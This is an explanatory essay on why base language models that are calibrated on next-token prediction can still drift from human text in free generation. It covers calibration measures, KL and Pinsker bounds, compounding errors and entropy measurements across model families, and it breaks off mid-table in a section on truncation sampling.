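# Why calibrated next-token predictions do not give calibrated text: base language models in free generation

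## What is calibration, and at which levels can a language model have it?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or parts of words). Given the text so far, called the prefix, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run a neural network over a very large body of mostly human-written text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Chat assistants start as base models and then go through post-training on instructions and human preferences, which changes their probabilities a good deal.

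Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are calibrated. Base models are often well calibrated in this sense when they predict the next token of human text. When a model generates text freely, however, it continues its own output, and its calibration on human text may not hold there. People also use the word "calibration" for several different properties, which causes some of the confusion.

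### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

For each prefix the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one. To get the probability of a whole text, multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

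A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, the product of the three. Two hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so even an excellent page of prose has a tiny probability, and people work with logarithms, which can be added instead of multiplied. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this multiplication rule allows the same model to be used either to predict text or to generate it, although a good prediction and a good generated sentence are different things.

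The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the log loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 on a token the model gave probability 0.5 and 4.6 on one it gave 0.01. No model reaches zero loss on new human text, because writers are not fully predictable.

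In training, the prefix in that formula is text from the corpus. If the model gave 90% to "dog" and the author wrote "cat", the next prediction still starts from "cat". This is called teacher forcing, and it means that the model's own choices never enter the prefix during training. In free generation, some rule picks a token from the model's prediction, the token joins the prefix, and the next prediction starts from there.

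The plainest rule, sampling at temperature 1, draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Sampling at a lower temperature divides the logits by a number τ below 1 before the softmax, so that

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/\tau)}$$

where g is the logit. This sharpens the distribution: at τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Greedy choice takes the top token every time. Beam search keeps several partial texts alive, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest product, which makes it an approximate search for the single most probable text. There are also truncation methods, such as top-k and top-p, which drop unlikely tokens before sampling. Only sampling at temperature 1 leaves the model's distribution as it is. Under any of the other rules the text comes from a different distribution, and a calibration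 test of the original one does not cover it.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by the probability the model gave, then count how often the predictions in each bin came true. Here is an invented example with 1,000 next-token predictions, each the model's top choice for some prefix.

| Average probability in the bin | Predictions | Share that came true | Gap |
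|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the rest. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the table down to one number by averaging the gaps, each weighted by the share of predictions in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

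N is the number of predictions, B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that came true, and conf is their average probability. For the table, ECE = 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.037. The ECE is low even though the model's most confident predictions are off by ten points, because they make up only 10% of the predictions.

A useless model can also have a low ECE. In the table, 339 of the 1,000 predictions came true, so a model that assigned a probability of 0.339 to every one of them would have an ECE of zero. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Binning can also hide errors, because errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists the choice of bins among the known sources of bias in ECE.

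The usual ECE counts only a language model's top token, but a sampler can pick any token. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, argued for calibrating the entire distribution because beam search compares several candidates at once. Computing a separate ECE for every token in the vocabulary doesn't work, because most tokens are too rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, found that 30% of tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer. They therefore pool all tokens into shared bins. This is an improvement, but with ten bins, every token with a probability below 10% falls into the same bin, so a model could spread that probability over the wrong rare tokens without the score showing it.

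### Token, text and meaning

Next-token calibration concerns single tokens after human-written prefixes. If a model is calibrated in this sense, about 70% of the tokens it gives a 70% probability are the ones the author wrote.

Nobody can count how often one particular page occurs, so to check calibration on whole texts, researchers can compare averages, such as how long the model's texts run, how often they repeat a phrase, and how surprising their tokens are. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study the last of these in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. A model has entropy calibration when the average surprise of its own texts, under the model, equals its log loss on human text. Calibration on single tokens does not guarantee calibration on whole texts. Trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two alone, are in Kalai and Vempala's words "naturally calibrated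 at the token level", but they mostly generate gibberish.

Then there is the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the question "What is the capital of France?", to which a model may answer in several ways that all amount to the same thing. Suppose it gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and leave out the token that ends the answer):

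| Answer | Steps | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The capital of France is Paris | "The" 0.35, "capital of France is" 0.60, "Paris" 0.98 | 0.21 |
| It's Paris | "It" 0.20, "'s" 0.70, "Paris" 0.95 | 0.13 |

The model's confidence that the answer is Paris is the total probability of all texts that mean Paris, which is 0.74 from these three plus the probability of any phrasings not listed. No single token's probability gives that total. The 0.40 is too low because it leaves out every answer that opens with another word. The 0.98 is the probability of "Paris" once the model has written "The capital of France is". In a less obvious case, a model could give a very high probability there after an opening it was unlikely to write. The 0.21 is for the whole sentence, and a longer sentence making the same claim would have a lower probability.

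Nakkiran and colleagues measure semantic calibration by sampling many answers at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. They take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and the model is semantically calibrated if that confidence matches how often the group's answer is correct. They find that base models are often semantically calibrated on question answering, provided the answers are short. Semantic calibration is a third property, and neither of the other two implies it.

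### How good is the evidence for next-token calibration?

Miscalibration raises log loss, so training should reduce it. If a model gives 70% to a class of events that happen 60% of the time, its average loss on them is 0.696. Moving the probability to 60% would cut that to 0.673 without the model learning anything else about the events, and training should find such a simple improvement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If multiplying all the model's probabilities above some threshold by one factor would lower the loss, the model is not yet at a minimum. They note that this result covers a single threshold and so is weaker than a low ECE. The calibration comes from the training and not the architecture, since softmax outputs are not guaranteed to be calibrated, as *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*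 (2024) also notes.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct test on running text. The researchers tested the Pythia models, eight base models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on samples from held-out parts of the Pile, their training corpus. At a random position in each text, they checked whether the model's token matched the actual next token. ECE stayed below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest model and the largest. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE settled at a low level early in training while accuracy kept rising. I think this is good evidence for a modest claim, since the bound of 0.1 is loose and text from the training distribution is the easiest case. Liu and colleagues, who measure error over the whole distribution, saw it fall steadily over the training of Baichuan-2 7B,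 another base model.

Much of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. OpenAI reports in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the pretrained GPT-4 was "highly calibrated" on the options A to D of MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, and that post-training reduced this. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern in six newer open-weight models. On MMLU, the base versions had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.10, and the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.42. But on such an exam one letter is the entire answer, so calibration on the token is also calibration on the answer, which is not the case in free text. The same six base models did much worse when the researchers asked them to write out a percentage for each option, with an ECE of 0.17 to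 0.52.

A low average calibration error does not show that the distribution is right at each prefix. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 2,687 prefixes, for each of which about forty people had supplied a next word. Measured against the word in the original passage, GPT-2, a small early model, had an ECE of only 0.02 (0.35 at temperature 0.5, so the sampling rule matters a lot). The human guessers, treated as a model, scored 0.14, which would make GPT-2 better calibrated than people. Ilia and Aziz take this as a sign that the measure is unsuitable. They compared the distributions directly, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.64 between GPT-2 and the human answers, and 0.42 between two halves of the human group. A good part of that 0.42 must be noise, since each half had only about twenty people,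 and guessing a word in an experiment differs from writing a text. Still, the model was further from the people than they were from one another, and it did worst where many continuations were plausible. An average can also hide poor calibration on particular subjects. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that models were uncalibrated even in simple settings.

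The claim that base models are calibrated on the next token therefore holds on average over human text, where the correct token is whichever one comes next in the text. If most people who write "You can't teach an old dog" continue with "new tricks", a calibrated model gives "new tricks" a high probability, whether or not old dogs can learn them. Kalai and colleagues note that large corpora contain many factual errors, which base models may reproduce.

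Researchers attribute the problems that arise when a model writes its own text to three things. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on human prefixes and generating from the model's own, together with any resulting harm. Error compounding means that earlier mistakes in an output make later ones more likely. The likelihood trap is the fall in quality when the model's probability for a text becomes very high, so searching for the most probable text can produce a bad one.

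## What does accurate next-token prediction guarantee about whole texts?

A model can have perfect average calibration on the next token and still almost always write texts that no human would write. Suppose every text in an invented language consists of ten coin results, and people write only ten heads or ten tails, each half the time. A model gives heads a probability of 50% at every step, whatever came before. Half of all the tokens in human texts are heads, so the model's calibration error is zero. When the model writes a text, it in effect flips a fair coin ten times. Only 2 of the 1,024 equally likely results are all heads or all tails, so 99.8% of its texts are mixtures that no human writes.

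The model is also entropy-calibrated. The tokens it generates and the tokens of human text both have an average surprise of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) under the model. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar remark about unigram models, which predict every word from its overall frequency alone. Such a model shows no mismatch in entropy when it generates because it is so crude.

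What the model lacks is accuracy given the full prefix. Once a human text has opened with heads, the next token is certain to be heads, and the model still says 50%. The calibration test pools this case with the texts that opened with tails, and the two errors cancel. The stronger condition is that for every prefix *s* that occurs in human text and every token *t*,

$$q(t \mid s) = p(t \mid s)$$

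where p is the probability that a human text continues this way and q is the model's probability. If this holds exactly, the multiplication rule makes the model's texts follow the same distribution as human texts. Exposure bias cannot arise in that case, because the model gives zero probability to any token that would take it outside the prefixes people write. Real models only approximate the condition, so it matters how small errors at each token add up over a text.

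### Adding up the errors

The usual measure of the error is the KL divergence. For whole texts x it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the model's distribution over texts is identical to that of human text, and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a text that people write. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that the total log loss on a text is, on average, the entropy of human text, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence. In the earlier example of the 70% forecast, the KL divergence is the avoidable part of the loss, 0.023 nats (nats are the units for natural logarithms).

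To get from tokens to texts, write both probabilities as products of next-token probabilities. The logarithm turns the products into a sum, with $x_{<i}$ standing for the prefix before token i:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

Now average both sides over human texts. The left side becomes the KL divergence of whole texts. For each term on the right, hold the prefix fixed and average over the tokens people write next, which gives the KL divergence of the next-token distributions at that prefix. Then average over prefixes, each weighted by how often it occurs in human text. The result is the chain rule:

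$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{<i}}\, D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)$$

In the coin language, the first token adds nothing to the total because 50% is the correct prediction there. Each of the other nine tokens adds 0.693 nats, for a total of 6.24. Calculating directly from whole texts gives the same result: people write ten heads with probability 1/2 and the model does so with probability 1/1,024, a ratio of 512, whose natural logarithm is 6.24. Log loss therefore penalizes this error even though the model is calibrated, and training would reduce it.

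The right side uses only human prefixes, but the left side concerns whole texts, so a test under teacher forcing does constrain what the model writes by itself. This is because probabilities add up to one, and a model that gives human texts nearly their true probability has little left for other texts.

### What the bound allows and forbids

Pinsker's inequality puts a number on "little". It concerns the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here an event can be any yes-or-no property of a text, such as containing a false date. With the divergence in nats,

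$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Suppose a model has a divergence of 0.001 nats per token. By the chain rule, the divergence is 0.01 nats for a text of 10 tokens and 1 nat for a text of 1,000, so the distance is at most 0.07 for the shorter text and 0.71 for the longer one. The table compares these bounds with the approximate distances for two invented models with this divergence. The "blundering" model matches human predictions, except that at each step it has a 0.001 probability of writing a token that no person would write there. The "tilted" model gives heads a probability of 52.2% in a language whose texts are sequences of fair coin flips.

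| Tokens | Total divergence (nats) | Pinsker bound | Blundering model | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

If 2% of human texts have some flaw, then at most 9% of the model's ten-token texts can have it. This holds for every flaw, including ones nobody has thought of. At 1,000 tokens the limit is 73%, which rules out very little, and from 2,000 tokens on it rules out nothing.

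A large distance need not mean bad text, though. The tilted model's 1,000-token texts contain about 522 heads on average instead of 500, which a statistician could detect but a reader wouldn't notice or care about. The blundering model is more worrying, because about 63% of its 1,000-token texts contain at least one token that no person would have written there. (The popular argument that accuracy decays exponentially with length starts from the same calculation.) The mathematics does not constrain what comes after such a token, because human prefixes never contain one. The divergence per token does not distinguish between these two models.

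We don't know how far a real model diverges from human text, because we don't know the entropy of human text. But the difference in log loss between two models is a lower bound on the weaker one's divergence, since the better one's divergence cannot be below zero. Braverman and colleagues list two models with perplexities (the exponential of the log loss) of 29.8 and 28.1 on the same corpus. The difference in loss is 0.059 nats per word, so the weaker model diverged from human text by at least that much, and Pinsker's inequality gives no information about its texts beyond about 34 words. Those models are old, and the gap to human text has surely narrowed since. But a figure like 0.001 is optimistic, and Braverman and colleagues conclude from the inequality that a small loss may give little control over the entropy of long generations.

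Even when the total divergence is small, a model can be badly wrong after a rare kind of prompt, because the divergence is an average over human prefixes and rare prompts add little to it. The bound, like a calibration test, also covers only sampling at temperature 1. Top-k sampling has an infinite divergence from human text because people sometimes write the tokens it drops. Its texts may well read better, but the bound can't be used to show that.

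### Errors that grow with the square of the length

Robotics researchers met the same problem earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. The program trains on situations the expert encountered, but once it acts, its own actions determine what it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this can make errors compound. Suppose the program errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. After its first error, it may reach situations the expert never visited, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. In a task of T steps, a first error at step t can then add a loss of up to T − t + 1. Multiplying this by ε and summing over all steps gives about εT²/2. If ε is only the average error probability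 across steps and the errors fall mostly on early steps, the extra loss can come close to εT², the bound the paper proves.

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 bad steps, while a learner that recovered right after each error would average about 0.1. At 1,000 steps, the bound allows every step to be bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of bad steps does grow with the square of the number of steps, and that Kääriäinen had shown this for sequence prediction in 2006.

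The square comes from two factors of T, the chance of leaving the expert's path and the length of what follows. If we judge a whole text once, as good or bad, only the first factor remains, as in the blundering model. The theorem makes no assumption about recovery, so it gives the worst case, not a forecast. It also fits language poorly because it counts every departure from the expert's action as an error. That makes sense when there is one right way to steer, but a model that writes "cat" where the author wrote "dog" has usually done nothing wrong, and even a perfect model would differ from the author very often.

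### Why log loss can avoid the growth

For training with log loss there is a much more favourable result, which Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate. It starts from the multiplication rule. Minimising the sum of the token losses is the same as picking the model that gives the highest probability to the whole training texts, so the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies to texts as single units. Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, and N the number of training texts. If the true distribution is itself in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model satisfies

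$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

Here D_H is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole texts, the square root of the sum of $(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)})^2$ over all texts. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average is at most D_H below the human average. Text length does not appear in the bound.

This is consistent with the chain rule. Errors still add up over a text, but longer training texts also provide more evidence about the model, so under these assumptions the error per token shrinks as the texts grow, rather than staying at a fixed value such as 0.001 nats.

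The assumptions are strong, however. The training texts must be independent samples, the optimiser must find the best model in Π, and the size of Π must not grow with the length of the text (as is the case for a network that uses the same parameters at every position). The formula also requires an impractical number of training texts for real networks. A billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, whose logarithm is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, so bringing D_H down to 0.1 would require more than two trillion training texts. The result still refutes the general claim that training on human prefixes must produce errors that grow with length.

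The most doubtful assumption is that the true distribution is in Π, since no network represents exactly how people write. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that without this assumption, there are cases where the best model in Π has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the true distribution, but log-loss training selects a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε²T, capped at a constant.

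A model with lower log loss can generate text that is less like human text, as an invented example with 1,000-token texts shows. Model A is perfect on 99.9% of texts, but on the remaining 0.1% it gives every token a probability ten times too low, which adds 2.3 nats of loss per token. Averaged over all texts, its divergence is 0.001 × 1,000 × 2.3 = 2.3 nats. Model B is slightly off everywhere, like the tilted coin, at 0.002 nats per token, or 2 nats in total. Training selects model B because its loss is lower. Yet almost all of model A's texts are indistinguishable from human ones (a distance of about 0.001), whereas model B's distance from human text is 0.68. Log loss depends heavily on how little probability a model gives to the rare texts it gets wrong, but a user who samples from the model hardly ever sees those texts.

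Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better training method could avoid the growth. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has the factor T in the worst case. A known statistical estimator reduces the factor to a constant, but it requires an impractical optimisation. For linear models with fixed features, a simplified class, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide T by any chosen constant, but this takes more computation. These are all worst-case results, so they don't show how often the data that developers actually use behave like the invented case.

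### A guarantee for checks of limited size

Cao and Vempala's guarantee does not assume that the model class contains the true distribution, but it covers only properties that a program of limited size can check in a window of k tokens. Such a program, called a distinguisher, reads a human prefix and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its average output on the model's continuations and on the human ones. If no distinguisher up to a certain size has an advantage above ε, the model's continuations are indistinguishable from human ones for that size and ε.

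The proof shows that any detectable flaw in a model gives a way to lower its loss. If a distinguisher has advantage α, then lowering the probability of the continuations it flags produces a somewhat larger model whose log loss is lower by at least α²/4k per token. So if a developer has found the lowest possible loss at one size, and a slightly larger size lowers it by less than ε²/4k, no such distinguisher can have an advantage of ε or more. The developer doesn't need to know what the distinguisher would have checked. The loss starts at the logarithm of the vocabulary size and cannot go below zero, so it can drop by a large amount only a limited number of times. A size picked at random from a wide enough range therefore meets the developer's condition with probability at least 0.9.

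Pinsker's inequality depends on the divergence from human text, which is unknown, whereas the theorem depends only on the change in loss between two model sizes, which one could measure. That change has to be tiny. For ε = 0.1 and a window of 100 tokens, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token.

Cao and Vempala stress that the size of the required model does not depend on the length of the document, and present this as an answer to accumulating errors. I read that narrowly, since in their definition the prefix always comes from human text. The guarantee covers 100 tokens written after one page or 50 pages of human text, but not 100 tokens written after 50 pages of the model's own text. Covering a generated text of 1,000 tokens requires a 1,000-token window, and the running time in the theorem grows exponentially with the window. The theorem also concerns recurrent networks, an older design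 than the transformers behind current base models, and it requires training to find the true minimum, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

### Texts that are hard to write in order

The exponential running time is probably unavoidable for some texts, such as those that give a large number and then its two prime factors. These texts are easy to produce by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. A model that writes from left to right must instead produce the number and then factor it, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for large numbers. Under that assumption, Cao and Vempala show that at sufficient length the distance between any efficient left-to-right model's texts and the real ones is at least 0.99. Such a model could still be calibrated on the digits by spreading its probability over the ones it cannot rule out, but the factors it wrote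 would almost always be wrong. The coin model has the same problem, but more training would not help here.

In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) build on earlier work to prove exactly when this obstacle arises. An efficient program can sample the texts token by token with a small KL error if and only if two quantities are close: the true entropy of the whole text, and the sum over all positions of how random the next token can appear to an efficient program that has read the true prefix. In the coin language the two are equal, since anyone who has seen the first token can predict the rest, so this obstacle does not cause the coin model's failure. With the factors the difference is large, because they have no entropy once the number is written but look random to any efficient program. The limit does not depend on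 data or training, because it holds even for a program built with full knowledge of the distribution. It does depend on the order of writing. Arnon and colleagues point out that a program that can insert tokens anywhere avoids the problem by writing the factors first and then putting their product in front.

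## Does a base model's text drift from human text as it gets longer?

The usual calibration check can't measure this drift. It compares the model's probabilities with the next token in a human-written text, and in free generation there is no human-written next token to compare with. Using the model's own samples instead wouldn't help, because sampling at temperature 1 picks a token with a probability of 70% about 70% of the time, so every model would pass, however bad its texts.

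Entropy calibration, a test that Braverman and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares two averages instead. With p for human text and q for the model, the log loss and the entropy at position t are

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[-\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr] \qquad H_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\bigl[-\log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr]$$

Both are the average surprise of the t-th token under the model. For the log loss, people wrote the text, and for the entropy the model did. The model is entropy-calibrated over texts of T tokens if

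$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_t$$

Cao and colleagues derive this condition from ordinary calibration. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities imply the right number of rainy days. Similarly, the entropy is the loss implied by the model's own probabilities, and it should match the log loss on real text. A model with too much entropy is underconfident and tends to write incoherent text, while one with too little is overconfident and tends to repeat itself. A perfect model meets this condition, but so do some bad ones, such as the coin model.

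A gap between the two averages can arise because the model's predictions are too flat or too sharp even after human prefixes, or because they are right after human prefixes but become flatter after prefixes the model wrote. To test for the first, researchers can fit the temperature at which the model gives human text the highest probability. This temperature is exactly 1 when the model's average entropy after human prefixes equals its log loss. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) reports fitted temperatures close to 1 for a range of small and medium-sized models, with 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code. *When Less is More* (2026) sorted each text's tokens into ten groups by the entropy of the model's prediction, then compared entropy with average surprise in each group. On human text, surprise rose almost one for one with entropy (a slope of 0.971). So if a model shows a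 large gap in free generation, most of it probably comes from the prefixes the model wrote.

### The first measurements

Braverman and colleagues had four models continue pieces of human text and measured the entropy of the 700th word over more than 500 such texts. The table gives their results as perplexities, which can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next word. The last column gives the difference in nats.

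| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text | Gap (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had a perplexity of 24 on human text and 61 when it continued its own, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely words. It had the lowest perplexity on human text and the largest gap of the models compared, but the models were trained on different texts, so their results aren't strictly comparable. GPT-2's result is also the least reliable, because OpenAI had not published its data and the test text was several *New York Times* articles instead.

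Braverman and colleagues also proved how large the gap can be in the worst case. If the model's divergence from human text is ε nats per token and its vocabulary has M tokens, the gap per token is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

This is Pinsker's inequality applied to the surprise of a whole text. The proof first mixes in a small share of uniformly random text, because otherwise the surprise of a single text would have no upper limit. With ε = 0.001 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is 1.7 nats at 10 tokens and 4.9 at 100. At 500 tokens it reaches 10.8, the entropy per token of uniformly random text, so it no longer rules anything out.

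No better bound is possible in general. Suppose that the blundering model from the previous section writes only random words after its first blunder. Its divergence is still only 0.001 nats per token, but by token 1,000 most of its texts have switched to random words. If human text has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, the model's text at that point has an entropy of about 7.8.

### Entropy in nineteen newer models

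Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger scale, with nineteen base models from four open families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from the online forum r/WritingPrompts, and solutions to programming contest problems. For each of the 5,000 examples per dataset, a model received the first 128 tokens of the human text, plus any story prompt or programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1. The researchers then plotted the average surprise at each position, separately for the model and human texts.

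On human text, the log loss was flat or fell slightly with position. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) also treats surprise per token as constant, fitting a line through the total surprise of texts of different lengths and finding a slope of 2.56 nats per token. On the models' own text, entropy was above the human-text log loss and kept rising, so the gap widened with length. It widened about as fast in large models as in small ones for Wikipedia and stories, but more slowly in the larger models for code.

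To quantify the effect of size, Cao and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the average gap against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The points fell roughly on straight lines, whose slopes are the scaling exponents. With an exponent of −0.5, for example, a model with a hundred times as many parameters would have a tenth of the gap. The last column of the table is my conversion of the newer families' exponents.

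| Dataset | Exponent predicted by theory | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Gap left in a model ten times larger (newer families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 | 74% |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 | 74% |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | 45% |

Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because developers now add a late stage of pretraining on cleaner, less varied data. They can't check this because only Pythia's training details are public. The exponents therefore mix the effects of model size, amount of data and kind of data.

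The researchers generated the texts with the full models but computed the probabilities with versions compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A compressed model assigns slightly lower probabilities to the full model's text than the full model would, which inflates the measured entropy somewhat. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the gap grows with text length and shrinks with model size on code.

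A model that wrote loops half the time and gibberish the other half could also have the same average entropy as human text. Cao and colleagues print samples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model continuing Wikipedia articles, sorted by entropy. At 0.07 to 0.8 nats per token, the samples include a long list of invented tropical storms and what the researchers describe as verbatim copies of training text. At about 2.5 nats, close to the human rate of 2.56, they read like Wikipedia. At 4.9 to 7.6 nats, they are incoherent strings of words or fragments of web code. The samples also show that entropy is a poor guide to whether text is true. One with an entropy of 0.82 fluently dates the outbreak of the Second World War to 1941, then describes events of 1940 as happening afterward.

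The newest models Cao and colleagues tested came out in 2024, and the longest texts in their study are about two pages. It is unknown whether base models from 2026 drift as much, but the small exponents for text give little reason to expect that size alone has removed the problem.

### How rare tokens might derail a model

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model of learning. The learner is trained on m tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α sets how quickly tokens become rare, so when α is small, rare tokens together make up a large share of the text. The learner counts how often each token occurs in this data. It then generates text by sampling in proportion to these counts, as long as every token in the text so far occurred at least twice in training. Once it writes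 a token that occurred only once, it is derailed, and all later tokens come from a distribution with higher entropy.

How often does that happen? Suppose the training text has ten tokens, three of which occur once. The learner writes one of those three with a probability of 3/10 at each step. In general, the probability is the number of tokens seen exactly once, divided by m. For a large training set and an unlimited vocabulary, its expected value is

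$$r = C_\alpha\, m^{\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1}$$

where C_α is a constant that depends only on α. More data turns some of the once-seen tokens into familiar ones, but it also brings in new tokens that the learner has met only once. When α is close to 1, the two effects almost cancel.

The exponents in the table's prediction column come from this formula. Cao and colleagues measured α from word frequencies and found 1.5 for code and 1.114 for stories. With α = 1.5, r falls with the cube root of m, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. For stories the exponent is about −0.10, so a tenfold reduction takes about 10¹⁰ times as much data. A training set of ten trillion tokens would have to grow to 10²³ tokens. With the newer families' measured exponent of −0.13, the factor is about 50 million, which is still impractical.

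The simple setting also accounts for the rising curves. If derailing adds Δ nats to the entropy of every later token, then for small r

$$H_t \approx H_0 + r\,t\,\Delta$$

because the chance that the text has already derailed grows with each step. Summed over a text, the excess grows with the square of its length, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case for imitation learning. With r = 0.0005 and Δ = 3, the entropy at token 1,000 is about 1.2 nats too high. (The straight line would give 1.5, but it overshoots once many texts have derailed.)

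The match between predicted and measured exponents is encouraging evidence that this explanation applies to real models, but it rests on three datasets, two of which have exponents near zero. Cao and colleagues say that more datasets are needed. For Wikipedia, the prediction of 0.089 is an extrapolation, because α is 0.918 and the formula holds only above 1. Real models also learn far more than word counts, and the argument applies to them only if ideas and phrases have the same kind of long tail as words. The setting also assumes that a derailed model never recovers, which the prefix-switching experiments in the next section test. The scaling experiment doesn't show that the rise in entropy begins at rare tokens.

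### What truncation and instruction tuning change

Truncation removes the unlikely tokens. To see the drawback, suppose people continue some prefix with one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model predicts exactly these probabilities.

| Temperature | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| 0.8 | 0.818 | 0.907 |
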